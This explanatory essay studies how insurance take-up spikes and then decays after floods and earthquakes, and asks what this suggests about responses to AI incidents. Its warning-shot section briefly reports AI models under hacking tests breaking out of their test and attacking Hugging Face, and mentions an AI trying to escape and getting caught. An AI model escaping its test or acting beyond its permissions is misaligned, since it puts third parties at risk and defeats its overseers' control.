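# How long protective behavior lasts after a disaster, and what this suggests about AI incidents

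## What is the pattern, and how is it measured?

After a large flood hits a community in the United States, more residents buy flood insurance, but the increase disappears over the next several years. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked the number of policies per resident in about 10,800 communities from 1990 to 2007. It peaked the year after a flood, at about 9% above its level the year before the flood, and within a decade the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Households that dropped their policies still faced much the same flood risk as when they bought them. Gallagher treats each community's yearly chance of a flood as fixed over the period, and the federal agencies that set the premiums and drew the flood maps broadly did the same.

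Gallagher calls this pattern "spike and decay" because protection rises quickly after a disaster, then falls back towards its earlier level. Any shock that leads people to take precautions, such as an earthquake, data breach, pandemic or industrial accident, raises the same question of whether those precautions will last. Some do. The sea defences that the Netherlands built after the North Sea flood of 1953 still stand.

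Most of the terms come from flood insurance. The take-up rate is the share of eligible households or properties that hold a policy, so a town with 1,000 eligible homes and 100 policies has a take-up rate of 10%. An American flood policy runs for a year and lapses if the holder does not renew it. The policy's tenure is the number of years the holder kept it before it lapsed. The take-up rate can stay steady even when many policyholders leave each year. If 25 of those 100 households drop out every year and 25 others join, the rate stays at 10% while the average tenure is only four years.

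Renewed protection, such as an insurance policy, an annual budget or the salaries of a security team, ends unless someone decides again to pay for it. One-off protection, such as a dike or a house braced against earthquakes, stays in place once it is built or installed, though it may need upkeep. If people stop thinking about floods, their insurance lapses at the next renewal date, but a dike keeps holding back water, at least for a while.

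### How an event study works

Floods strike different places in different years, so a chart of national insurance sales by calendar year would mostly blur their effects together. An event study instead lines up many cases by the date of the event and measures the average change before and after it. Here is an invented example showing the number of insurance policies in three towns.

| | Two years before | Year before | Flood year | 1 year after | 4 years after | 9 years after |
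|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (flood in 1995) | 100 | 100 | 108 | 110 | 105 | 101 |
| Birch (flood in 1999) | 202 | 200 | 214 | 218 | 208 | 200 |
| Cedar (flood in 2003) | 396 | 400 | 436 | 432 | 412 | 396 |
| Average change from the year before | 0% | – | +8% | +9% | +4% | 0% |

The columns show years before or after each town's own flood instead of calendar years. The researcher calculates each town's percentage change from the year before its flood, then averages the changes in each column. Each town counts equally, even though Cedar has four times as many policies as Alder. The bottom row shows the averages, which jump, peak and then slowly fall back.

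The "two years before" column shows whether policies were already rising before the flood. If they were, the flood can't explain all of the rise afterwards. Miller (2023), in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*, describes such pre-event estimates as a kind of placebo test. A flood that has not happened yet should have no effect. Gallagher found no visible trend in the years before a flood.

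In the three-town example so far, only floods change the number of policies. Other factors also mattered in the real data, where the national total grew from about 2 million policies in 1980 to 5.5 million in 2007. If policies in all three towns would have grown by 3% a year even without a flood, Alder's count in 1995 would be up by about 11%, with only 8 percentage points due to the flood. To isolate the flood's effect, the researcher subtracts the growth in Birch and Cedar, which had not yet flooded in 1995, from Alder's.

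This works only if Alder would have changed in the same way as the other towns had it not flooded. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, and *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the method depends on it. The assumption fails, for instance, if states pass a law because the outcome it affects is already rising. Floods suit the method well because nobody chooses when they happen, but breaches suit it less well because a hacked company may have been neglecting its security for years.

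Growth also complicates the word "baseline", which can mean the level of protection before the disaster or the level expected without the disaster. At 3% growth a year, a town could go from 100 policies before its flood to 116 a year after it and 134 nine years after it. The count would never fall, even though the flood's effect had appeared and then completely disappeared. Event studies measure decay relative to what would have happened without the disaster, and raw counts may never show it.

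Gallagher makes all these comparisons at once, with a single regression equation:

ln(takeup_ct) = Σ β_τ W_cτ + α_c + γ_st + ε_ct

The left side is the logarithm of policies per person in community c in year t. Each W_cτ is a switch that equals 1 when the community is τ years past a flood (or before one, if τ is negative) and 0 otherwise. The term α_c accounts for permanent differences between communities, such as elevation, γ_st accounts for whatever affected the whole state s in that year, and ε_ct is the unexplained remainder. The β_τ, one for each year around the flood, are the numbers in the bottom row of the table. Gallagher leaves out the switch for the year before the flood, so every β measures a change from that year. A community can have two switches on at once. For example, floods hit Hazlehurst, Georgia, in 1991 and 2004, so in 2000 it counted both as nine years after one flood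 and as four years before another.

Comparing the average before an event with the average after it can hide a rise followed by a fall. Abadie and colleagues show this with American laws that let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. A single before-and-after estimate, using states that had not changed their laws as a comparison, gives a change of −0.22 divorces per 1,000 people a year, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Year-by-year estimates from the same data show divorces about 0.3 per 1,000 higher for the first seven years, then dropping, eventually to about 0.4 below what they would have been without the laws. Averaging over enough years could hide a spike in insurance in the same way.

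Even with the full curve, it is hard to date the end of an effect. Gallagher's nine years is the point after which the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, which depends partly on how noisy the data are. The American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016), a summary of the same study, uses the study's longer series of county floods, going back to 1980, and reports that the effect fades over about 15 years. A half-life, the time an effect takes to fall to half its size, is often easier to determine. In the invented towns, it is a little under three years from the peak.

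### Nine percent is not nine percentage points

A 9% rise in policies is relative to the number already held. If 100 of a town's 1,000 eligible homes have policies, a 9% rise adds 9 policies and lifts the take-up rate from 10% to 10.9%. A rise of nine percentage points would add 90 policies and lift the rate to 19%.

The 9% rise adds little protection because it is relative to a low base. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed American properties have no flood insurance. In a town where 30% of homes are insured, a 9% rise would bring coverage to 32.7%, so even at the peak, 673 of every 1,000 homes would be uninsured, compared with 700 before. People do respond to floods, but the typical response is a modest increase in coverage, which then fades.

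The choice of unit also affects the comparison between towns. If the number of policies grows by 5% in two towns, one with a 10% take-up rate and the other with 40%, take-up rises by half a percentage point in the first and two points in the second. Abadie and colleagues warn that trends that are parallel in logarithms (roughly, in percentages) won't be parallel in levels, so a researcher has to choose one and defend the choice.

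### What insurance can and cannot show

Protection is one of several things that jump after a disaster, and they can last for different lengths of time, so anyone who says "the response faded" has to specify which one. The others are attention (what people read, search for and talk about), belief about risk (the probability they would give for another disaster if asked), spending by households, firms or governments, and rules such as building codes and licensing laws. A person can stop reading about floods within a month and still think one is likely. A budget can outlast the worry that produced it because nobody has got round to cutting it, and a rule can stay on the books long after officials have stopped enforcing it.

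Researchers often use insurance purchases to infer what people believe about risk, and American flood insurance is unusually well suited to this. Ordinary home insurance excludes flood damage, so households must decide separately each year whether to buy flood cover at a known price, and the federal programme records their choice. A flood does not raise a home's premium. Between 1996 and 2005, the average premium rose by only 0.6% a year after inflation for newer buildings and 1.5% for those from before 1975. If purchases jump after a flood while the price and the underlying flood risk stay about the same, the natural explanation is that people have changed their minds about the risk. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because recent disasters come to mind more easily (the availability heuristic) or because people revise a probability in proportion to new evidence (Bayesian learning).

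Insurance purchases are a misleading measure of belief when they change for other reasons, such as price or legal requirements. Congress passed reforms in 2012 and 2014 that raised premiums yearly for many older houses in high-risk zones, and a household that then dropped its policy may have been just as worried as before. Federal law also nominally requires some owners in the floodplain to hold flood insurance, and we can infer little from a required purchase about what the owner believes. This seems a small problem for Gallagher's period, because enforcement was weak and Gallagher calculates that about 97% of buyers bought by choice. Choi and colleagues deal with it by measuring take-up in places where the insurance is voluntary.

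People moving away is harder to account for. Gallagher's records give the number of policies in each community, but they don't identify the holders or separate new policies from continuing ones. If a family that lived through the flood sells its house and the buyers never take out a policy, the count drops by one even though nobody has forgotten the flood. It would drop by the same amount if the family had stayed and let its policy lapse. The curve therefore shows a decline in each community's coverage, and other data are needed to tell how much of it comes from individuals giving up their insurance.

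### Warning shots, fire alarms and trigger events

In discussions of AI, the event that might set off a spike is a "warning shot", meaning an incident short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger evident and could prompt action. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a serious breach with limited immediate consequences, which many people called a warning shot in roughly this sense.

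Other definitions require different levels of harm. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term in this field to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. It describes a broad use that covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, and a narrow one that requires disastrous consequences such as mass death. An AI system that tries to escape and gets caught before doing harm qualifies only in the broad sense. The EA Forum's *Warning shot* reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction by making people more worried about the next catastrophe.

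Both of those pages also include the public's reaction in their definitions of a warning shot, so an event that nobody worried about doesn't count as one. That makes it awkward to study how people react to warning shots. It seems better to use the term for events that could prompt action, and then check whether they did.

In this literature, a fire alarm for AI would be anything that makes it socially acceptable to be alarmed. The idea comes from Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which starts from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley. They had groups of three students answer questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke, and five of the eight groups did nothing. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors feigning indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people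 hold back because they don't want to look foolish, and that an alarm frees them to act because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under the door. An AI fire alarm need not involve any damage, and AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* associates it with AI reaching a high level of capability rather than with AI misbehaving.

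The term "trigger event" comes from the theory of protest. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists these definitions together and acknowledges that people use them inconsistently. It describes a trigger event as a "highly publicized, shocking incident" that dramatically reveals a social problem to the public. A warning shot that the developer kept quiet about would not be a trigger event.

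The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is often cited as a precedent, but its effect is hard to separate from trends that began earlier. AI Impacts rates the harm it caused as too small to measure, yet no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades. AI Impacts also records that, before the accident, safety regulation was already tightening and utilities had already cancelled many planned plants. The "two years before" column is meant to reveal this kind of earlier change, but with one accident in one country there are no other towns to average over. Any claim about the effect of a single AI incident will have the same weakness.

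After an AI warning shot, how long would attention to safety and spending on it stay above what they would otherwise have been? And what, if anything, would keep part of the response in place once the attention was gone?

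## How long do gains in flood insurance last?

Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968 because private insurers thought they could not cover floods on their own. The federal government sets the prices and pays the claims, and private companies sell most of the policies for a fee. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) reports 5.65 million policies in December 2010, at an average price of $593 a year. Each year, the company handling a policy sends the homeowner a renewal notice.

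Until 2021, the price of flood insurance depended mostly on the building's features and which of about ten nationally defined zones it was in. The riskiest zones make up the 100-year floodplain, where the chance of a flood is at least 1% in any year, or about one in four over a 30-year mortgage. Premiums did not change after a flood because the home stayed in the same zone. The law requires flood insurance for floodplain homes with federally backed mortgages, but banks may ask for proof only when they issue the loan.

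### The rise after a flood

Most of the 9% rise that Gallagher found came in the year of the flood, when policies per person rose by 8%. These figures come from the 1990–2007 data, in which a community counts as flooded only if the federal government paid to repair something there, such as a road or a public building. Only about a third of the communities in counties with a declared flood disaster met that test.

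Gallagher then repeated the analysis for 1980–2007, with about 9,600 communities. The repair records don't go back that far, so this analysis counts every community in a declared county as flooded. The peak was again 9%. Such a loose definition probably lowers the estimate, but Gallagher could also account for floods as far back as 1958, which may make up for it. A town that flooded in 1978 would still have had extra policies in 1980, so ignoring that flood would make the town's baseline look too high and the effect of its next flood too small. When Gallagher left out the floods before 1980, the estimates were one to two percentage points lower and the effect was shorter.

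When a community flooded again, its insurance coverage rose and fell in the same way as before. This makes it less likely that coverage declines because towns build flood defences after a disaster and their residents then need less insurance. So does the fact that most large American flood-control projects were finished before 1980.

The cost of a flood made no detectable difference to how insurance take-up rose and fell. Gallagher compared floods above and below the median cost, $20 of federal aid per resident. But this comparison is crude. The costlier half includes floods that cost $25 per resident and one that cost $12,440, so the average could hide an unusually strong response to the very worst disasters. There may have been such a response to Hurricane Katrina. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues report that the number of policies nationwide grew by 14.3% in 2006, the year after the hurricane,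 and by no more than 4% in any other year from 2001 to 2009.

### Three years, five years or nine?

Other researchers find a similar rise that disappears sooner. *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities* (Kousky, 2017) examines states on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts from 2001 to 2010. It finds that a hurricane raised the number of policies by 7.2% the next year, and that the effect was gone by three years after the storm. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2023) finds a 7% rise in the year after a flood disaster declaration and no remaining effect after five years.

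| Study | Places | What counts as the event | Largest rise | When the effect is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher | United States, 1990–2007 | Declared flood disaster with damage to public property in the community | 9% | After nine years |
| Choi and colleagues | US locations where flood insurance is voluntary | Declared flood disaster | 7% | After five years |
| Kousky | Atlantic and Gulf states, 2001–2010 | Hurricane passing through the county | 7.2% | By three years |

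Part of the gap between Kousky's and Gallagher's results comes from the events they study. Kousky counts a county as hit if the centre of a hurricane passed through it, according to Resources' *Buying Flood Insurance after the Hurricane*. Some hurricanes do most of their damage by wind, whereas all the floods in Gallagher's 1990–2007 data led to repair costs.

Region probably doesn't explain why the three studies' estimates differ. Choi and colleagues find that the gains fade faster in inland states than in states on the Gulf and Atlantic coasts, so a study of coastal states should find a longer effect than a national one. But Kousky's study, which covers coastal states, finds the shortest effect of the three.

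The estimates depend slightly on the controls. When Gallagher uses national yearly controls instead of separate ones for each state, insurance rises about two points more in the flood year and the effect lasts one year less.

Statistical power may matter more. Suppose that five years after a flood a town still has 3% more policies than it otherwise would. That effect would be statistically significant in a study with a margin of error of two percentage points, but not in one with a margin of four. Gallagher had 18 years of data from almost the whole country, which makes small remaining effects easier to detect. Some of the gap between the estimates of three years and nine could therefore come from differences in precision rather than in how quickly the gains faded.

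Choi and colleagues also find a substantially larger rise when there was another flood the year before. Gallagher finds repeated spikes of similar shape, which could still be consistent with this if most of those floods came further apart, after much of the first response had faded.

### Insurance as a condition of aid

Federal aid rules are another reason why three years might be a turning point. Households in high-risk areas that accept federal grants to repair their homes must buy flood insurance and keep it for at least three years, according to *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (Petkov and Ortega, 2024). Kousky found that take-up rose by 5% where the government offered such grants. Excluding the policies that the aid rules required, a hurricane raised purchases by 1.5%, about a fifth of the total effect.

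This is a problem for treating insurance purchases as a measure of belief, and it seems to conflict with Gallagher's calculation that about 97% of buyers bought by choice. The two can be nearly reconciled, because an average over all policyholders can hide what happens just after a disaster. Suppose a county has 100 policies and a hurricane adds seven, five of them because of the aid rules. The rules then account for fewer than one in twenty of all the policies but for most of the new ones. Gallagher's percentage also concerns mandatory purchase laws in general.

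The aid rules don't fully explain the rise in insurance, though, because it also rises in places that received no aid. Gallagher found that in communities outside the flooded counties but in the same local television market, policies rose by around 3% and stayed higher for six years. That is about a third of the rise in flooded communities, and larger than Kousky's estimate for voluntary purchases after a hurricane.

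Television markets are large and irregularly shaped, so some viewers live far from a flood in their market, while some people near the flood watch stations from another market. The Minneapolis market, for example, stretches more than 400 miles, from the Iowa border almost to Canada. Gallagher found that insurance rose by the same amount throughout a market with a flood, regardless of distance from the flood. Among nearby communities in other markets, insurance rose only in the counties closest to the flood. From 2003 to 2007, local stations in markets with a flood carried more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. The rise in insurance was also larger when the flood covered more of the market.

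A flood hundreds of miles away is weak evidence about the risk to one's own house. Viewers responded just as much when the flooded places had a flood history unlike their own, so they don't seem to have weighed how relevant the news was. Television may not be the only influence, since people in the same television market also share newspapers, employers and relatives. Petkov and Ortega cite Hu (2022), who found that people's insurance decisions responded to floods that hit faraway friends.

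### Inside and outside the floodplain after Hurricane Sandy

After Hurricane Sandy flooded New York City in October 2012, the number of flood insurance policies inside the floodplain rose by about 45% the following year, then returned to its old level by the fourth year. Petkov and Ortega could estimate how much of the response came from the aid rules because special group policies for aid recipients are listed separately in the insurance records. These group policies made up 50% to 70% of the increase. After three years, their holders could stay covered only by switching to ordinary insurance at a much higher price, and most dropped their cover. So much of the familiar decline after a disaster came, in this case, from the end of a legal requirement.

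Just outside the floodplain, the increase lasted. Before Sandy, areas within 250 metres of the floodplain's edge had about 26 policies for every 100 houses. No insurance mandate applied in this strip, and the storm flooded roughly a third of its buildings. By 2013 take-up had risen by about 17 percentage points, and it was still near that level in 2021, when the data end.

*Learning from experience* (Petkov and Ortega, 2025), the published version of the study, attributes this to people who flooded for the first time and concluded that their homes were less safe than they had thought. That explanation fits the policies they bought, since nearly all the extra policies were of a type that the programme offered only outside the floodplain, to homes that had flooded at most once before. But these policies cost only around $400 a year, and insurance inside the floodplain cost substantially more.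 The difference between the two areas could therefore reflect surprise, price or both, and I don't think data from one storm can separate them.

Draft flood maps that the city received in early 2013 enlarged the floodplain and might have prompted some of the purchases, but they were probably not the main cause. Petkov and Ortega found that purchases just outside the floodplain rose by a similar amount in the three months before most of the maps came out and in the three months after.

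Houston may not have followed New York's pattern. Hurricane Harvey caused extensive flooding outside the floodplain in 2017, but the number of policies there rose only briefly, according to EconoFact's *Fewer US Homes Are Insured Against Floods, Even as Risks Are Rising* (2024). The article links the rise to the three-year rule for aid recipients.

### How long households keep a policy

Michel-Kerjan and colleagues used records of individual policies across the whole programme from 2001 to 2009, and followed each new policy until it lapsed. Unlike counts of policies in a town, these records can show whether the same households stay insured. The median new policy lasted between two and four years. The table gives the share of new policies still in force after each number of years, for policies bought in three different years.

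| Year of purchase | New policies | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 841,000 | 73% | 49% | 39% | 29% | 20% |
| 2004 | 986,000 | 78% | 65% | 55% | 38% | – |
| 2006 | 1,299,000 | 73% | 59% | 48% | – | – |

The 2006 row includes the rush of buyers after Katrina. Fewer than half of the 2006 buyers still had their policies three years later, a slightly smaller share than among people who bought in 2004. People in this programme usually keep their policies for only a short time, with or without a recent disaster.

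That could account for much of the decay in Gallagher's curve. Suppose a flood adds 9% to a town's policies, the new buyers drop out at the same rate as those who first bought in 2001, and nobody replaces them. The extra policies would shrink to about 3.5% of the original total after three years and 1.8% after eight, about when Gallagher's effect becomes undetectable. On this rough calculation, the effect could fade even if people who buy after a flood keep their insurance as long as other buyers do, because the flood stops bringing in additional buyers.

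Some lapses happen because people move, since a policy ends when its holder sells the house. About 16% of people in national surveys had moved within the past year, but between 22% and 33% of new flood policies lapsed in their first year. People stayed in one home for a median of five to six years, longer than the median policy lasted. Gallagher's evidence on moving is mixed. After a flood, insurance fell quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed fairly high in shrinking ones, but counties with many newcomers did not differ significantly from counties with few.

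In a later article for the magazine Resources, Kousky looked at everyone who held a policy on a single-family home in 2012 and found that close to 30% had kept it for more than six years. This looks more reassuring than the survival table because a count of current holders overrepresents people who keep their policies for a long time. If ten households a year buy a policy for one year and one household a year buys a policy and keeps it for ten years, half of the policies in force at any time belong to long-term holders, even though only one in eleven buyers becomes one.

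Kousky also found that long-held policies were more common in riskier places. In floodplains exposed to storm surge, 41% of policies had been held for more than six years, compared with just under 35% in inland floodplains and about 23% in the lowest-risk areas. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in tenure between new policies inside and outside the floodplain. They left out policies that began before 2001, and the difference in tenure may be among those long-standing policyholders.

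On average, making a claim did not affect how long people kept their flood insurance, but the size of the claim did. People who made a small claim in their first year kept their insurance longer than people who made no claim, perhaps because they had seen it pay out. Those whose first-year claims exceeded 75% of their cover dropped their insurance sooner. Some of their houses may have been unliveable, and some owners may have thought another big flood was unlikely so soon.

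*Flood experience and access to insurance contribute to differences in homeowners’ post-disaster adaptation* draws on a survey of 719 homeowners in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands whose homes flooded in July 2021. Those who received insurance compensation were more likely to take adaptation measures afterwards. This supports the idea that a payout encourages further protection, but the finding is about adaptation, not how long people keep their insurance.

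### When the price goes up

Some homeowners drop their insurance even though they can hardly have forgotten the risk. *Household Take-up of Subsidized Insurance* (Collier, Huber and colleagues, 2022) studied about 2,000 "severe repetitive loss" properties, each with at least four claims of more than $5,000 within ten years. Insurance was cheap for these owners, with a median premium of about 19 cents per dollar of expected claims.

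A law passed in July 2012 raised premiums for owners of repetitive loss properties by 25% a year from October 2013, until the price matched the risk. The flood insurance programme had written to tell them that their old rate was subsidised and that the increases would stop at the full-risk rate. Collier and colleagues compared these properties with about 475,000 homes that had paid the same rates before the reform but did not face the increases. About a quarter of the owners of repetitive loss properties gave up their insurance because of the reform, within roughly two years of its passage.

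Half of this drop came before the two groups' prices diverged. Cancellations also rose and fell with negative media coverage of the reform, which suggests that people were reacting to news about the price as well as the price itself, though Collier and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the coverage caused the cancellations. Extra paperwork may also have discouraged some owners from renewing, because from October 2012 insurance agents had to collect new photographs and details for repetitive loss properties at renewal.

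A broader reform, Risk Rating 2.0, began in October 2021 for new policies and in April 2022 for renewals. It replaced the zones with a price for each property, based on factors such as its distance from water and the cost of rebuilding. New customers pay the full price from the start, but increases for most existing customers are capped at 18% a year.

Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky (2025), in *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake*, grouped zip codes by how much the reform would eventually raise the typical premium and compared each group with the zip codes facing the smallest increases, of 8% or less. By October 2024, the number of new policies was down 11% where the increases were moderate and 39% where premiums would nearly double or more. Existing policies were down 5% to 13% and still falling. Poorer areas lost more. In the group with the steepest increases,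 new policies fell 60% in the poorest quarter of zip codes and 32% in the richest.

Some of these households may have moved to private insurers. Between December 2021 and December 2023, the federal programme lost 224,000 residential policies while private companies gained 75,000, so switching could explain at most about a third of the loss. EconoFact estimates that the reform caused about half of the decline in 2023, or 83,000 policies, and that the other 81,000 would have been lost anyway.

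The 18% cap spreads the price increases over several years. A household whose full price is twice its old one faces five annual increases to reach it, and may drop its policy at any of them. If it bought the policy after a flood and drops it a few years later because of the price, the lapse would look just like fading concern. The new formula also counts a property's past claims, so a flood can now lead to a higher premium. For floods since the reform, researchers will have to separate the effect of that higher premium from any change in people's beliefs about the risk.

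## Why did earthquake insurance in California fall after the Northridge earthquake?

In the summer of 1989, the geographer Risa Palm surveyed homeowners in four California counties about earthquake insurance. That October, the Loma Prieta earthquake killed 62 people in and around the San Francisco Bay Area and caused about $6 billion in damage. Palm surveyed homeowners in the same counties again in 1990 and 1993, so her results cover insurance purchases before and after the earthquake.

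Standard home insurance in California excludes earthquake damage, and mortgage lenders generally don't require separate coverage for it. For the first survey, Palm and Hodgson (1992, *Earthquake Insurance*) mailed a 13-page questionnaire to a random sample of people living in detached houses they owned. About 1,800 people replied, with response rates between 58% and 70% depending on the county. *Demand for Disaster Insurance* (Palm, 1998) gives the share of respondents with earthquake insurance in all three surveys.

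| County | 1989 (before Loma Prieta) | 1990 | 1993 | Rise, 1989–1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara (Bay Area) | 40.4% | 50.9% | 54.0% | 13.6 points |
| Contra Costa (Bay Area) | 22.4% | 29.3% | 36.6% | 14.2 points |
| Los Angeles (south) | 39.6% | 45.8% | 51.6% | 12.0 points |
| San Bernardino (south) | 29.2% | 34.6% | 42.6% | 13.4 points |

Earthquake insurance in Santa Clara County, close to where the Loma Prieta earthquake struck, rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year. It also rose by 5 to 6 points in the two southern counties, hundreds of miles away, so less than half of Santa Clara's rise was additional to theirs. Some of that difference could be chance, because there were only a few hundred respondents per county. By 1993 all four counties had gained between 12 and 14 points. Insurance in Santa Clara never fell, but the other counties' gains had caught up in a little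 over three years, and the extra rise disappeared much as it did in the flood studies. The comparison is rough, because Palm links some of San Bernardino's rise to the 1992 Landers earthquake, and news of Loma Prieta may have encouraged purchases throughout the state.

The surveys probably overstate how many people had earthquake insurance. In Los Angeles County, 52% of respondents said in 1993 that they had it, but insurers' records for the end of 1994 show earthquake cover on only 36% of insured houses (Roth 1998, *Earthquake Insurance Protection in California*). People who care about earthquakes may be more likely to answer a survey about them, and some owners wrongly believe their ordinary home policy covers earthquakes.

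Palm asked insurance buyers to rate reasons for their purchase from 1 to 5. They gave the highest ratings to worry that an earthquake would destroy or badly damage their house, followed by having most of the family's wealth in the house, expecting damage to exceed the deductible (the part of a loss that the owner pays), and doubting that government aid would pay for rebuilding. They gave very little weight to advice from friends, estate agents and lenders. Owners without insurance thought it was too expensive or didn't expect major damage.

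Homeowners' beliefs about whether an earthquake would damage their house predicted whether they had insurance better than the house's location did. In Santa Clara in 1989, 57% of insured owners thought a major earthquake was at least somewhat likely to damage their home seriously, compared with 27% of uninsured owners. Palm and Hodgson found no significant difference in the two groups' distance from known faults. *After a California Earthquake* (Palm 1992) found that after Loma Prieta, homeowners thought the risk was higher, but most still did nothing to protect themselves. Those who had suffered damage were more likely to buy insurance.

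### How the market broke down

Since 1985, California has required companies that sell home insurance to offer earthquake coverage and to repeat the offer every two years, though customers can decline it. Insurers lobbied for this law, which also protected them from court rulings that made ordinary home policies pay for earthquake damage.

On January 17, 1994, a magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck Northridge, in the San Fernando Valley of Los Angeles. The first estimate of insured losses was $2.5 billion, but by July 1995 it had risen to $12.5 billion. That was more than all the earthquake premiums that insurers had collected that century, though Roth points out that few buildings were insured against earthquakes for most of that time. Homeowners across the state heard that insurers were paying an average of $30,000 to $50,000 per home around Northridge, and many wanted earthquake insurance.

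After the earthquake, insurers decided that they could not risk selling any more earthquake insurance. The law required them to offer it with every home policy, so they cut back on selling home insurance. According to *The California Earthquake Authority* (Marshall, 2017), a history by that organisation's general counsel, these restrictions eventually affected about 94% of the market. Buyers need home insurance to get a mortgage, so the shortage threatened house sales across the state.

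Insurers asked the legislature to repeal the offer requirement. The legislature refused, but in 1995 it let them meet the requirement by offering a "mini-policy". The policy covered the full value of the building, with a deductible of 15% instead of the usual 10%, but paid at most $5,000 for belongings and $1,500 for living elsewhere during repairs.

The California Earthquake Authority (CEA), a publicly managed, privately funded nonprofit, opened in December 1996. It took over the earthquake risk from the insurers that joined, which at the start had 72% of the home insurance market. At first it sold only the mini-policy, and the law required its prices to cover the full expected cost of claims. In 1990, insuring a typical wooden house had cost $2 to $2.50 a year per $1,000 of cover. The CEA charged about $3 for a wooden house on good soil, and up to $6 or $7 in riskier places, for a policy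 that paid out less.

The deductible is a percentage of the insured value, not of the damage. If a house is insured for the $600,000 it would cost to rebuild, an owner with a 15% deductible pays the first $90,000 of any loss.

| Damage to the house | Payment with a 10% deductible | Payment with a 15% deductible |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $80,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| $150,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
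| $600,000 | $540,000 | $510,000 |

At $3 per $1,000, this policy costs $1,800 a year. The Los Angeles Times explained in 2017 that the CEA subtracts the $90,000 deductible from the claim, so the owner doesn't have to pay it before receiving any money. The owner does need that $90,000 to finish the repairs. Roth estimates that a house must be within 20 miles of the fault or on poor soil to suffer damage worth 15% of its value, so many buyers could expect to pay for years and collect nothing even after a large earthquake.

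### From a third of homes to a tenth

*California earthquake insurance unpopularity* (Pothon, Gueguen and colleagues, 2019) combines 18 data sources into a history of the market. The table shows the share of insured homeowners who also had earthquake cover and what they paid for it on average, in 2015 dollars.

| Year | Take-up rate | Average yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 31% | $511 |
| 1996 | 33% | $606 |
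| 1997 | 21% | $753 |
| 2000 | 17% | $850 |
| 2006 | 14% | $1,035 |
| 2011 | 13% | $1,157 |
| 2016 | 15% | $980 |

The number of residential earthquake policies fell by 46% from 1996 to 2000, while the number of home insurance policies grew by 7.5%, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Coverage Experience Five Year Trend* (2002). In the Los Angeles area, about 40% of homes had earthquake insurance in 1994 and 16% in 2014, according to the California Earthquake Authority's *More Californians risk financial catastrophe 20 years after Northridge earthquake*. The official statewide rate at the end of 2016 was 10.8%, which is lower than the 15% in the table because it includes renters, and only about 5% of renters were insured.

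### Was it forgetting?

Forgetting explains little of the fall, though the CEA's chief executive, Glenn Pomeroy, blamed the low numbers in 2014 on "out-of-sight and out-of-mind" thinking and on misconceptions about the insurance. Forgetting Northridge could only undo a rise that the earthquake had caused, and there was little rise. About 40% of homes around Northridge had insurance when the earthquake struck, and the share stayed the same throughout 1994 because insurers were trying not to sell more. Take-up in California also fell far below its baseline, whereas after floods it returns to its baseline. Marshall puts the statewide rate before Northridge at only about 25%, but even from there it fell by more than half.

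That baseline may have been high because people remembered earlier earthquakes. Northridge was California's sixth notable earthquake since 1983, and insurance take-up had been only about 5% in the early 1970s. In the quiet years after Northridge, homeowners may have gradually stopped thinking about all of these earthquakes.

The timing, however, suggests that the new policies caused the fall. In 1996, more than two years after the earthquake, a third of homeowners still had earthquake insurance. The share dropped to 21% in 1997, when most earthquake policies became mini-policies and prices rose. Memories of the earthquake are unlikely to have faded that abruptly. By one estimate, take-up was only 22% in 1995, which would suggest an earlier fall, but Pothon and colleagues rate the data behind that estimate as weak.

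They also try to separate price from perceived risk, using a formula for the share of homeowners who buy:

take-up = [ (r / (1 − r)) × (K / P) ]^(1/β)

Here r is homeowners' estimate of the chance that a destructive earthquake will hit their home in any one year, K is the value of the house, P is the yearly premium and β measures how much people dislike risk. Fitting the formula to data from 1997 to 2016 gave r = 0.027% and β = 0.93. With a house worth $604,124 and the 2016 premium of $980, predicted take-up is about 14%. If homeowners had instead put the yearly chance at 0.038%, the historical average, predicted take-up would be 21%. For take-up to reach 50% without any change in perceived risk, the premium would have to fall to $310. Pothon and colleagues conclude that price is the main obstacle.

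The average premium rose by 40% from 1996 to 2000. By this formula, that increase alone would have cut take-up from 33% to about 23%, but take-up fell to 17%. The remaining six percentage points could be due to reduced coverage, the higher deductible, fading worry or some mixture of these.

Even this rough split is uncertain, because the formula assumes that perceived risk stayed constant from 1997 to 2016. Premiums rose for most of that period while Northridge receded into the past, so the formula would count any decline caused by forgetting as an effect of price. It also ignores deductibles by assuming that insured owners expect their policy to cover all damage. The only evidence that everyone would buy insurance at a very low price comes from a short-lived state fund that covered the first $15,000 of damage in 1992, but membership was compulsory. Two of the paper's four authors worked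 for the insurer AXA.

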